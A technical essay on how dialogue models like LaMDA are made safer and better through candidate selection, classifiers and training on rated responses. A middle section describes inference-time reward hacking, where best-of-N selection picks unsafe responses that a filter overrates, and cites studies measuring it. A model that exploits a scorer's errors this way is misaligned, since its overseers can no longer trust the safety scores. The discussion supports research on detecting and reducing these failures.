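The scores reported in the LaMDA paper don't show how much of the gain came from filtering candidates with a classifier and how much came from training on the 800,000 turns. The abstract describes filtering as a promising way to improve safety, and it may well be. But a developer who can use only one of the two methods can't tell from these results which to choose, or whether using both would be much better.

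A further test would be to fine-tune the model on 800,000 turns chosen at random. Half of LaMDA's pre-training data was text other than forum dialogue, such as encyclopedia articles and pages about programming, so training on any conversation might have made its responses more specific, even without the classifiers.

### When no candidate is good

Selection helps only if the generator produces something worth selecting. If each candidate has a probability g of being good, the chance that at least one of N is good is

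1 − (1 − g)ᴺ.

When g is 5%, 16 candidates include a good one 56% of the time, and 64 candidates do so 96% of the time. When g is 0.1%, the figures are 1.6% and 6%. Since g varies with the context, extra candidates help most with messages the model can already answer fairly well, and hardly at all with those it rarely answers well. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) cites a related theoretical result that the average quality of the selected responses may stop rising as N increases when the generator rarely produces good ones.

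If a user asks which oils to take for a kidney infection and every candidate response contains dangerous advice, even a perfect safety classifier can only reject them all. Thoppilan and colleagues don't explain what LaMDA did in such cases. The program could generate more candidates at a higher temperature, or send a fixed message saying that it can't help. The fixed message is safer, but developers should count how often it appears, because a model that refuses to answer half the questions can still get an excellent safety score.

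Poor quality needs a similar rule, because the ranking formula always produces a winner, even if the best candidate has a P(sensible) of 0.3. With a minimum quality score, the program would ask the user to rephrase the question when no candidate reached it, instead of sending nonsense. If this happens often on one subject, the developer needs better training text or corrections on that subject, because generating more candidates won't help.

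### How selection exploits the classifier's errors

Generating more candidates also creates a problem when good responses are available. The classifier overrates some responses and underrates others, and the highest-scoring candidate is likely to be one it overrates. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

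Suppose that every candidate has a 70% chance of being sensible, and that the classifier's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. With one candidate, the average prediction is 70%. The highest of 16 predictions averages about 84%, and the highest of 256 about 93%. The developer sees the predicted quality rise even though the response the user gets is no more likely to be sensible.

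Choosing the highest-scoring candidate does no harm if the classifier makes the same kinds of error on good and bad responses, but it is dangerous if the classifier greatly overrates a rare kind of bad response. Suppose that 1% of candidates are unsafe, pass the safety filter and score higher than any safe response. The program will send one whenever it appears, which happens 15% of the time with 16 candidates, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500. This can happen even if the filter is very accurate on average.

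Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, tested a system that filters and ranks responses much as LaMDA does. They took 714 prompts from three collections designed to provoke harmful responses, and generated 256 responses to each with Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available language model. Llama Guard removed candidates with a safety score below 0.95, and a model called Beaver ranked the rest by quality. The researchers then used a separate classifier to decide whether the selected response was unsafe. The share of selected responses that passed the filter but were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256.

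Almost all of the unsafe responses selected from 256 candidates had outscored at least one safe candidate. Only 1.6% of cases had no safe candidate that passed the filter. The ranking model, Beaver, was therefore the main cause of the increase. The researchers confirmed this by replacing it with another model, Skywork, which reduced the share of unsafe responses to 6.8% with the same candidates and safety filter.

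LaMDA's ranking formula could have had the same weakness as Beaver, because it doesn't include safety. If someone asks how to lose weight quickly, a detailed crash diet may well score higher for specificity and interestingness than advice to lose weight gradually. If the filter misses the crash diet, the ranking will favour it. Thoppilan and colleagues don't report scores for different numbers of candidates, so we can't tell whether this happened. Wachi and colleagues also got their results using harmful prompts and ranking models different from LaMDA's, and the classifier that judged safety makes errors.

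Noisy labels make such errors more likely. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% of the labels were noisy, which is about how often people disagree when they compare responses. Selection began to make the results worse beyond 16 candidates. A developer who saves money on raters and gets noisier labels may therefore have to use fewer candidates.

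*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that selection can keep improving as candidates are added if correct responses dominate the very highest scores. The outcome depends on which responses the classifier scores highest, and its average accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor guide to that.

The program can limit the effect of overrated responses by choosing among the high-scoring candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores. A simple version uses the temperature formula for drawing tokens, with the candidates' scores in place of the tokens' raw scores. In the earlier example, with C removed and a temperature of 0.5, the program would send B 82% of the time and A 18% of the time. The program no longer sends an overrated response every time, but it also sends weaker responses more often.

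*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends this kind of hedge because the winner's curse becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that moderate randomness helped robots choosing among 75 possible actions. Cautious selection doesn't always help, though. Wachi and colleagues tried a different form, which chose unsafe responses 8.7% of the time with Skywork and 256 candidates, compared with 6.8% for simply taking the top score.

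Developers can also average the scores of several classifiers, since they may not all overrate the same responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces the problem without eliminating it, presumably because classifiers trained on similar data share some errors. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, adjusting the number of candidates to the difficulty of each problem can work better than using the same number every time. A chatbot could generate two candidates for a greeting and more for harder questions.

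The best safeguard is to have people rate the responses that the system selects. A developer could select from 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates for the same contexts, mix the results so that raters don't know which is which, and stop increasing the number when the human scores stop rising. If the classifier's scores keep rising after that point, the increase comes only from its mistakes. The selected responses that raters reject are also useful training examples, because the classifier wrongly gave them high scores.

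## Training the model directly on good and bad responses

If a model rarely produces a good candidate response, the developer has to change what the model writes. Training directly on the ratings can do this without a selection step. Most of the methods need a single label per response, so the developer first combines the answers to the separate questions, for example by labelling a response good if it is sensible, specific and safe, and bad otherwise.

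### Fine-tuning on good responses only

The simplest method is to discard the bad responses and fine-tune on the rest. For a context x and a good response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

This is the pre-training loss applied only to the response. Google did much the same with the 800,000 turns that LaMDA's classifiers selected.

Discarding bad responses wastes labels that the developer has paid for. When annotators first filtered conversations for the Korean chatbot, Bae and colleagues obtained 47,091 good examples and 18,583 bad ones, so training only on the good ones would have discarded 28% of the examples. Unsafe responses make up a smaller share of LaMDA's safety data, but they are the only examples of what Google wanted to prevent.

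The model also can't learn which alternatives to avoid. Suppose it gives one good reply a probability of 0.2, another good reply 0.3 and a bad reply 0.3. Training on the first reply might raise its probability to 0.6. If the other replies lose probability in proportion, the second good reply and the bad one both fall to 0.15, so the model is still as likely to give the bad reply as the good one it wasn't trained on.

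Fine-tuning on good responses is still a strong baseline. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared it with several methods that also use worse responses, on models with 1.4 to 30 billion weights. For models with up to 7 billion weights, the extra training brought virtually no improvement. The researchers expect larger gains with better base models, or when the fine-tuning text differs more from the rated responses. A developer should try fine-tuning on good responses first and keep a more complex method only if it does better.

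### Putting the rating in front of the response

Developers can also train on bad responses without teaching the model to produce them on request. LaMDA's classifier examples put the label after the response. If a developer moves the label in front and applies the loss to the response, the model learns to write text that fits the label. A training line might then read

What's up? SENSIBLE 1 INTERESTING 0 RESPONSE not much

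In conversation, the program adds SENSIBLE 1 INTERESTING 1 after the user's message, and the model continues from there. (The lines are illustrations.) By Bayes' theorem, a model that learned this perfectly would produce responses with the probability

p(y | x, good) = p(y | x) × p(good | x, y) / p(good | x).

The model would therefore write its usual responses, but each would become more or less likely depending on its chance of a good rating. This method needs only ordinary training, and it can keep several ratings separate. But if few training responses are both safe and interesting, the model will have learned little about how to respond when the program requests both. The model also still learns to write bad responses, and may produce them if the label has only a weak effect.

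Ethayarajh and colleagues tested a version with one marker for good responses and another for bad ones. It never clearly beat methods that measure the model's change from its starting point, and it did significantly worse on models with about 13 billion weights or more. GPT-4 judged the responses.

### Lowering the probability of bad responses

Unlikelihood training uses the ordinary loss on good responses and a different loss on each token of a bad one:

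loss = −log(1 − p(bad token)).

A bad token with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 2.30, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 0.11, so training concentrates on the bad tokens that the model is most likely to write. The developer multiplies the loss on bad examples by a weight and adds it to the loss on good ones. If the weight is too low, the bad examples have little effect, and if it is too high, the model may become less fluent.

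When the loss lowers one word's probability, it doesn't control which other words become more likely. Suppose the next word is one swear word with probability 0.6, another with probability 0.3, or a polite word with probability 0.1. If training cuts the first to 0.2 and the other two keep their proportions, the second swear word rises from 0.3 to 0.6. *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that identified this risk of making other unwanted tokens more likely.

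A rating also covers the whole response, but unlikelihood training lowers the probability of every token in a bad response. In the Korean chatbot's "Would you like to walk with me?", the problem is "with me", but the loss also lowers the probability of "Would", "you" and "like". Good responses that begin the same way will mostly offset this in a large and varied dataset, but if the dataset is small, the chatbot could stop asking questions.

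Raters could mark the words at fault, but this takes longer and doesn't always help. For example, "I don't like movies" contradicts an earlier statement about science fiction films, even though none of its words is wrong by itself.

Bae and colleagues faced a similar problem with whole conversations. When an annotator marked a turn as bad, they used that turn as a bad example and the earlier turns as good ones. They dropped every later turn because the bad response might have spoiled the context. This filtering kept only 30.4% of the generated turns. In a second stage, annotators chatted with the bot and pressed a "Fix" button whenever it broke a rule. The rejected response became a bad example, and a large language model wrote replacements until the annotator accepted one. This stage added 10,829 good examples and 3,529 bad ones.

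### Comparing each bad token with an alternative

The CRINGE loss gives the model an alternative to each bad token. For every token in a bad response, training takes the model's most probable other tokens and draws one at random, with better odds for the more probable ones. If s is the raw score of the bad token and s′ that of the alternative, the loss is

loss = log(1 + exp(s − s′)).

With s = 2 and s′ = 1, the loss is 1.31. If training reverses the scores, the loss falls to 0.31. The model still trains on good responses with the ordinary loss.

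Nobody has rated the alternative, so it may be just as bad. In the swearing example, the second swear word would be the alternative 75% of the time, and training would make it more likely. Adolphs and colleagues address such errors by repeating the process. They train a classifier on the original labels, have the improved model generate new responses to the training contexts, label these with the classifier and train again. If the model has switched to the second swear word, the classifier can mark it as bad.

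Adolphs and colleagues report that one round of training beat most of the methods they compared, including unlikelihood training, and that a second round improved the results further. The tests covered safe replies, contradictions and open conversation. Repeating the training takes more work because the developer has to generate and label new text and retrain the model. The classifier also makes labeling errors, and each round trains the model on more of them.

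### Scoring every possible next token

Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, add a second output to the network. The usual output gives the probability of each possible next token. The second gives a separate probability, for every token in the vocabulary, that adding it keeps the response good. The program multiplies the two:

new probability ∝ p(token) × p(good if this token comes next)^γ,

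where ∝ means that the program rescales the results to sum to 1, and γ controls the influence of the second output. This worked example shows the next word after "Would you like to walk with":

| Next word | Usual output | Second output | Result with γ = 1 | Result with γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| me | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| friends | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| someone | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

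LaMDA's classifier could reject a finished response containing "with me", but DIRECTOR can steer the model away from "me" before it writes the word. Arora and colleagues' best safety model used a γ of 5 during generation.

To train the second output, they copy the rating of the whole response to each of its tokens. "Would" therefore gets a bad label in one response and a good label in another, and the second output learns how often responses that begin this way are good. It might give "Would" a probability of 0.7, and the probability would drop sharply only at "me". The copied labels help the model find the word that makes a response bad, provided the data includes enough similar beginnings with different endings.

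The rated text has only one next token at each position, so the ratings train only one of the thousands of values in the second output there. Arora and colleagues improved most of their results by also training the other values towards 0.5, which means "unknown".

DIRECTOR's two outputs share most of the network, so it generates text at close to normal speed. Methods that run a separate classifier on possible next tokens were 8 to 40 times slower than the original model. But sharing the network made DIRECTOR slightly worse at predicting ordinary text in some experiments. Freezing the shared part prevented this but weakened the second output. The developer also has to change the network's architecture. Some of the safer replies were more generic. DIRECTOR did better at avoiding repetition than unlikelihood training on single tokens, but slightly worse than a more compute-intensive version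 of that training that generates whole sequences.

### A reward from the change in probability

KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, and BCO, or Binary Classifier Optimization, train on good and bad responses to different contexts. They measure how much more probable a response has become since training began. If p₀ is the starting model's probability for the response and p is the current model's, the implicit reward is

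r = β log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)),

where β is a constant, often 0.1. For example, r is 0.5 if each token of a 20-token response has become about 28% more probable.

The formula comes from reinforcement learning. Suppose that a developer wants responses with a high reward R(x, y), but subtracts β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting probabilities. The best possible model under this rule is

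p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging gives

β log(p*(y | x) / p₀(y | x)) = R(x, y) − β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a given context, so the log ratio ranks the responses in the same order as the reward does. A developer can therefore train the log ratio instead of building a separate reward model.

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat r as the raw score of a yes/no classifier. If σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), BCO's basic losses are

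good response: −log σ(r − d)

bad response: −log σ(d − r),

where d is a reference point. As a worked example, with r = 0.5 and d = 0.2, the loss is about 0.55 if the response is good and 0.85 if it is bad. Training raises r for good responses and lowers it for bad ones.

BCO's justification comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of responses to the same context. If r₊ is the reward of the better response and r₋ that of the worse, DPO's loss is −log σ(r₊ − r₋). Jung and colleagues show that

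−log σ(r₊ − r₋) < −log σ(r₊ − d) − log σ(d − r₋).

To see why, let a = r₊ − d and b = d − r₋. The right side is the logarithm of (1 + e⁻ᵃ)(1 + e⁻ᵇ), which expands to 1 + e⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ + e⁻ᵃ + e⁻ᵇ. The left side is the logarithm of just the first two terms, so it is smaller because the other two are positive. Lowering BCO's loss therefore lowers an upper bound on DPO's. Since the right side has separate terms for good and bad responses, the developer can average each over its own examples without needing pairs.

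KTO takes its form from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues define r without β and put β inside σ. With the definition of r used here, their losses are

good response: λ₁ − λ₁σ(r − βz₀)

bad response: λ₀ − λ₀σ(βz₀ − r),

where z₀ sets the reference point and λ₁ and λ₀ are weights for good and bad responses. If both weights are 1 and βz₀ is 0.2, the response with r = 0.5 has a loss of 0.43 if it is good and 0.57 if it is bad. Apart from the weights and the reference point, the main difference is that KTO has no logarithm, so its loss levels off for responses far from the reference point in either direction.

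Neither method solves the problem of having one rating for many tokens. The log ratio adds up the changes across the response, and training pushes the probabilities of all its tokens in the same direction. But this push weakens once a bad response as a whole has become improbable enough.

### Choosing the reference point

A reference point stops the model from lowering its loss by raising the probability of everything it tends to say. In KTO, the reference point is z₀, the KL divergence, which is the average log ratio of responses that the current model would write. If training raises the probability of good responses indiscriminately, z₀ rises too and the loss hardly improves.

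Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate z₀ by pairing each context in a training batch with the response to another context, averaging the log ratios and replacing a negative average with zero, because generating new responses would be slow. They use mismatched pairs because the rated responses are unusually good or bad for their own contexts. Removing z₀ lowered the score on school mathematics problems by 4.0 points and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, by 3.6 points.

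BCO sets d halfway between the average r of good responses and the average r of bad ones. This gives the tightest upper bound on DPO's loss that a single reference point allows. In tests by Jung and colleagues, adding this midpoint to the plain classifier loss clearly improved the results.

How a developer computes the midpoint, d, matters when one label is more common than the other. Suppose good responses average r = 1 and bad ones r = −1, so the midpoint is 0. If nine-tenths of the batch is good and the developer averages all the rewards together, d becomes 0.8, and training pushes typical bad responses down only about half as hard as it should. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) criticizes BCO for this drift. Jung and colleagues' formula avoids the problem by averaging each class separately, but software that pools the rewards would not. Ma and colleagues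 keep a separate running average for each class, which also helps when a batch contains few bad responses.

### Unequal numbers and different contexts

LaMDA's safety data has 41,810 safe responses and 6,538 unsafe ones, so without weights the safe responses would dominate KTO's loss. If n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of good and bad examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights for which

λ₁n₁ / (λ₀n₀) is between 1 and 1.5.

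With λ₁ = 1, λ₀ would need to be between about 4.3 and 6.4 for LaMDA's data. For tasks such as preventing toxic responses, the researchers suggest giving bad examples more total weight than good ones, which would mean a λ₀ above 6.4.

KTO worked well with the opposite imbalance. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good examples, set λ₁ to 13.33 and still got better results than with DPO. *MR-Align* (2025), which uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual, describes the method as robust to label imbalance. But that robustness depends on the weights. When good and bad examples were equally common, halving λ₁ cut the BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6 to 30.5.

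Good and bad responses may also come from different contexts. If a model writes well but codes badly, most good examples will be about writing and most bad ones about code. Training could then teach the model to avoid the way it answers coding questions without showing it a better way. BCO allows for this by multiplying the loss on each bad response by

p(good | x) / p(bad | x),

which a small classifier estimates from the context alone. In a worked example, a bad response has a weight of 4 in a context where 80% of the responses are good and 0.25 where only 20% are.

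Giving less weight to bad responses where the model fails most often seems backwards, but it helped in a test by Jung and colleagues. They took most of the good examples from one task and most of the bad ones from another. On the second task, BCO with these weights improved the model, while KTO and BCO without the weights made it worse than before training. The ratio assumes equal numbers of good and bad labels, so with LaMDA's safety data, a developer would have to divide it by 6.4 to keep the bad responses from counting far too much.

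### How wrong labels affect each method

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 responses are unsafe, and that the labels miss 30% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flag 2% of the safe ones. The responses with good labels will include 30 unsafe ones, and those with bad labels will include 18 safe ones:

| Label | Really safe | Really unsafe | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 882 | 30 | 3% |
| Bad | 18 | 70 | 20% |

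Fine-tuning on good responses would teach the model to imitate the 30 unsafe responses labeled good, but would only leave out the 18 safe ones labeled bad. Rating-conditioned training would also teach it to imitate the 30, and to associate the 18 with the bad marker. Unlikelihood training and CRINGE would train the model to avoid the 18. A developer who trains on bad responses should therefore check the bad labels first, especially when there are few of them.

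DIRECTOR can handle some disagreement among raters because its second output is a probability. If raters wrongly mark advice to see a doctor as unsafe half the time, that output might settle near 0.5. But a γ of 5 could then nearly eliminate the advice, because it would multiply the probability of the decisive word by only 0.03 before rescaling, compared with 0.77 for a word with a score of 0.95.

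KTO and BCO treat suspicious examples differently. The table shows how strongly each pushes up a response labelled good, measured by the slope of the loss with respect to r. KTO's weights are 1:

| r minus the reference point | BCO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| −6 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

If a response is labeled good but training on other examples has made it much less probable, the label may be wrong. BCO gives such a response the most weight, while KTO gives it almost none. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this low weight protects KTO from noisy labels, although it may also keep the model from learning correct but difficult examples. If that happens, they suggest a lower β and more passes through the data.

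KTO's protection against wrong labels is probably limited, and the model will still learn from many of them. When training begins, r and KTO's reference point are both zero, so wrong labels have their full effect. With β at 0.1, each token of a 20-token response would have to fall to about 22% of its original probability for βr to reach −3, if the reference point stayed at zero.

Experiments have not clearly shown which of the two loss shapes is better. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that adding a logarithm to KTO lowered its scores by 11.0 points on school mathematics and 9.4 on BIG-Bench Hard. Jung and colleagues found that BCO, which has the logarithm, did better than KTO on several sets of good and bad responses. Both results can be correct because BCO also differs from KTO in its reference point and weights. Neither comparison measured the effect of deliberately wrong labels.

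### A recent test in which bad examples hurt

Ma and colleagues, whose paper appeared in May 2026, trained models to write in a particular user's style. They used the user's past texts as good examples and other users' texts as bad ones, in equal numbers. Many of the "bad" texts were perfectly good writing, so the experiment resembles training on a large number of wrong labels. The scores are for ROUGE-1, which counts the words that the output shares with the user's own text:

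| Task | Starting model | Good texts only | KTO | BCO | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 0.357 | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.398 |
| Product reviews | 0.289 | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.353 |
| Reddit posts | 0.253 | 0.278 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.291 |
| News headlines | 0.200 | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| Paper titles | 0.514 | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.539 |

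KTO and BCO did worse than fine-tuning on good texts alone in all five tasks, and worse than the starting model on headlines and paper titles. Ma and colleagues think this happened because the training penalized things that good writers have in common.

Their corrected method estimates how much of the "bad" set is really good. Let e be that share, B the average loss on the set when training treats it as bad, and G the average loss that the good examples would have if they too were treated as bad. Since B mixes the losses of good and truly bad examples, the loss on the truly bad ones is

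(B − eG) / (1 − e).

If the corrected loss is negative, training uses zero instead. In the earlier example, 18 of 88 labels were wrong, so e is about 0.2. If B is 0.60 and G is 0.90, the corrected loss is 0.525. A developer could estimate e for crowdworkers' ratings by having experts recheck a sample of the responses they rated bad. As with the correction for known error rates in classifier training, the result is less reliable if the raters' mistakes are concentrated in one subject.

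The experiment's results may not carry over to rated dialogue. Nobody had rejected the responses used as bad examples, and ROUGE-1, like BLEU, can give a good text a low score for using different words from the reference text. KTO may also have been at a disadvantage because Ma and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.000001, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting at 0.000005. Jung and colleagues also used 0.000001.

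Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that if the rate is too high, r can fall for both good and bad responses, when only the bad ones should become less likely. Developers should therefore plot the average r of each class during training. If r is also falling for the good responses, the model is losing behaviour that the raters approved.

### Methods compared

| Method | Data needed | Use of bad responses | Cost | Typical failure |
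|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good responses | Good responses | None | One ordinary training run | Faults remain because the model never sees what to avoid |
| Rating-conditioned training | Good and bad responses | The model imitates them under a bad label | One ordinary training run | The requested label has little effect |
| Unlikelihood training | Good and bad responses | Lowers the probability of each token | An ordinary run, plus tests to set the weight | Harmless words become rarer, or other bad words more common |
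| CRINGE | Good and bad responses, plus a classifier for repeated rounds | Lowers each token relative to an alternative | Low for one round, higher with new text and retraining | The alternative is also bad |
| DIRECTOR | Ordinary text, plus good and bad responses | Trains a second output that steers each token | A changed network, with little loss of speed | Replies become generic, or a doubtful label blocks good ones |
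| KTO | Good and bad responses, without pairs | Lowers the whole response, with less push at the extremes | The starting model's probabilities, plus tests of weights and learning rate | Ignores correct examples that are hard to learn |
| BCO | Good and bad responses, without pairs | Lowers the whole response, with most push on those far above the reference point | The starting model's probabilities and a small classifier of contexts | Keeps pushing on wrong labels |

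## What a small rated dataset can teach and how to test it

All these methods use very little rated data compared with the text used in pre-training. Thoppilan and colleagues say perhaps the most noteworthy part of their study is that LaMDA became better and safer with labelled data amounting to less than 0.001% of its pre-training data. They don't give the unit, but the claim is plausible if they mean words. LaMDA's pre-training data contained 1.56 trillion words, and 0.001% of that is 15.6 million. The about 209,000 turns Google collected for quality, safety and factual claims would exceed that total only if they averaged more than about 75 words each.

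The percentage is a poor guide for other projects. It leaves out the 800,000 turns that LaMDA's classifiers selected for further training, which needed no new ratings but depended on the old ones. A developer with a tenth of Google's pre-training text also couldn't assume that a tenth of the labels would do, because the number needed depends on the faults the model has to learn. The safety counts are more useful, especially as shares of all the rated responses:

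| Label | Responses | Share of all rated responses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41,810 | 86.5% |
| Unsafe for any reason | 6,538 | 13.5% |
| Harm | 5,570 | 11.5% |
| Bias | 2,560 | 5.3% |
| Misinformation | 1,260 | 2.6% |

The last three rows add up to 9,390 labels on 6,538 responses, so between 24% and 44% of the unsafe responses had more than one label. The table doesn't show how many violations there were of each of the 22 safety rules. Some rules may have had thousands of examples and others only a handful.

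### Why a few thousand labels can be enough

A classifier with random initial weights would have to learn English from the rated responses before it could tell an insult from a compliment. A pre-trained model has already processed many insults, along with people's replies to them, so its activations already differ between insults and compliments. It mainly has to learn from the labels which of these differences corresponds to "unsafe".

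Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how many labels this takes. A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers inside a language model as its input, while the model's own weights stay fixed. They trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labels. Their measure of error is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen good example as worse than a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0. For one family of models, Qwen2.5, and the task of spotting false statements, the error roughly followed

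error = F + (0.5 − F) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N), where F = 0.15 × N^(−0.22).

N is the size of the model in billions of weights and D is the number of labels. F is a floor that more labels can't lower. The formula gives these errors:

| Labels | 0.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights | 72 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
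| 1,000,000 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The formula is typically off by about 0.03, and by 0.115 at worst, so the table is only a rough guide. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the smallest model needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its floor, and the largest needed 240.

A developer who has reached the flat part of the curve should therefore try a larger model before paying for more ratings. In one case, according to fitted curves, a model with 7 billion weights would need 14,900 labels to reach an error of 0.13, and one with 14 billion would need 7,230. The best classifier design also depends on the number of labels. On a model with 32 billion weights, a simple probe that used one layer at the last token outperformed a more complex one that used every layer at every token, but only with fewer than about 9,100 labels. The complex probe did better with more.

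Probes can learn to detect some faults from very few labels. On several public safety datasets, they came close to their best performance with only 32 labels, because the words alone often revealed the answer. Obscenity in dialogue is probably also easy to recognize from the words alone, unlike bad medical advice.

These results probably overstate how much a small rated dataset can teach. Wu and Wei used matched pairs of one good and one bad example, so half of their examples were bad. They took most answers from existing sources or had an AI model write the pairs, rather than relying on a few crowdworkers' votes. The formula for the floor fitted least well on policy violations, where the labels came from a mixture of human votes, listed categories and AI judges. The test examples also resembled the training examples. The curves therefore describe how fast a classifier learns a fault that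 is common in its data.

### Faults that the labels barely cover

If a fault appears once in 10,000 responses, a random set of 48,348 responses will contain about five examples of it. If it appears once in 100,000, the set has a 62% chance of containing none. A chatbot that sends a million responses a day would still produce the rarer fault in about ten of them. Adversarial conversations make examples more likely to appear in the set, but only for faults that the testers think of provoking.

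A classifier can sometimes recognize a fault that was missing from its training data. For example, an unfamiliar slur often appears in the same kind of sentence as a familiar one. Recognition is less likely when the harm depends on an unusual combination of context and response. "Yes, go ahead" is fine when someone asks about eating the last piece of cake, but dangerous when they ask about doubling the dose of a medicine. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) faced this problem at Google, where some advertisements become offensive only when they appear beside a particular search. The team had very few examples to train on because such cases are rare and human labelling is expensive.

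Other faults don't appear in any single response. Thoppilan and colleagues give the example of a model that rarely refers to women as chief executives when talking about management. Each response could be acceptable, so raters would label them all safe. A developer would have to generate hundreds of responses to the same question and count how many refer to women as chief executives.

The scarcity of unsafe responses also makes a classifier's alarms less reliable than its accuracy suggests. As a worked example, take 1,000 responses with LaMDA's mix of labels and a classifier that catches 80% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones:

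| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 108 | 27 | 135 |
| Safe | 86.5 | 778.5 | 865 |

The classifier is right in 108 of 194.5 alarms, or about 56%. Its overall accuracy is 89%, hardly better than the 86.5% for a classifier that never raises an alarm. If only 1% of responses in ordinary use were unsafe, the same classifier would be right in about 7% of its alarms. Developers should report the share of violations caught and the share of safe responses flagged, because overall accuracy and the share of correct alarms both change with the proportion of unsafe responses.

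### More labels or better ones

Classifiers can learn from surprisingly poor labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested this with reward models, which are scorers trained on pairwise comparisons. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in 10% of the pairs lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half of its training labels were random. Accuracy fell less on the safety questions than on most others, perhaps because unsafe responses are often easier to recognize than slightly worse ones.

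Accuracy may not reveal the damage from wrong labels, though. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the average gap between the scores of better and worse responses halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for one model, and about 33% for another. A program that always picks the higher score may be barely affected, but one with a fixed safety threshold could start letting more bad responses through. A model trained entirely on random labels ranked responses by length. A developer can check for this by measuring how strongly a classifier's scores correlate with response length.

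More data can compensate for random errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested 300,000 comparisons, of which 33.6% had the wrong label. The trend found with clean labels persisted, but the fit was slightly looser, and the researchers suspect that more data would be needed to average out the noise. The earlier formula for random errors, which fits pairwise data only roughly, implies that those 300,000 labels would be about as useful as 32,000 perfect ones. The errors in all these experiments were random or artificially introduced, so the results don't show that a classifier can recover from a misunderstanding that most raters share.

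Most direct comparisons of label quantity and quality come from outside dialogue. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) compared human labels with labels from a language model, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged tweets that are right with the share of true cases found. With 1,497 labels each, training on human labels gave scores 2.9 to 3.3 points higher. Using more than seven times as many AI labels (11,451) narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points, and choosing a model and labelling the tweets cost less than 70 cents in total. For an easy classification task, a developer could let a model label most of the training data and pay human raters for the test set and the difficult cases.

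*Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) reports both kinds of improvement in one experiment on classifying camera images. Replacing one annotator's labels with the same number of crowd labels raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Roughly doubling the crowd labels, from 6,147 to 11,934, added another 4.1 points. Part of the first gain may come from the test, which used crowd labels and so marked a model down for learning the single annotator's habits. On a simpler choice between good and poor images, where the annotator and the crowd agreed about 90% of the time, switching to crowd labels still raised accuracy by 3.0 points.

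*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025), a secondhand blog summary of work at Google, reports that the company replaced about 100,000 crowd labels with 250 to 450 expert labels. Agreement between experts and a model with 3.25 billion weights then improved by 55% to 65%. Over five or six rounds, the experts labelled examples near the boundary where the model struggled. Their accuracy may not explain the whole improvement, since crowd labels for the same difficult examples might also have worked better than 100,000 labels for random ones. For a dialogue model, a developer could send experts the responses with a predicted risk near the safety threshold. The experts should also label some random responses, because this method misses dangerous responses that the classifier rates as safe with high confidence.

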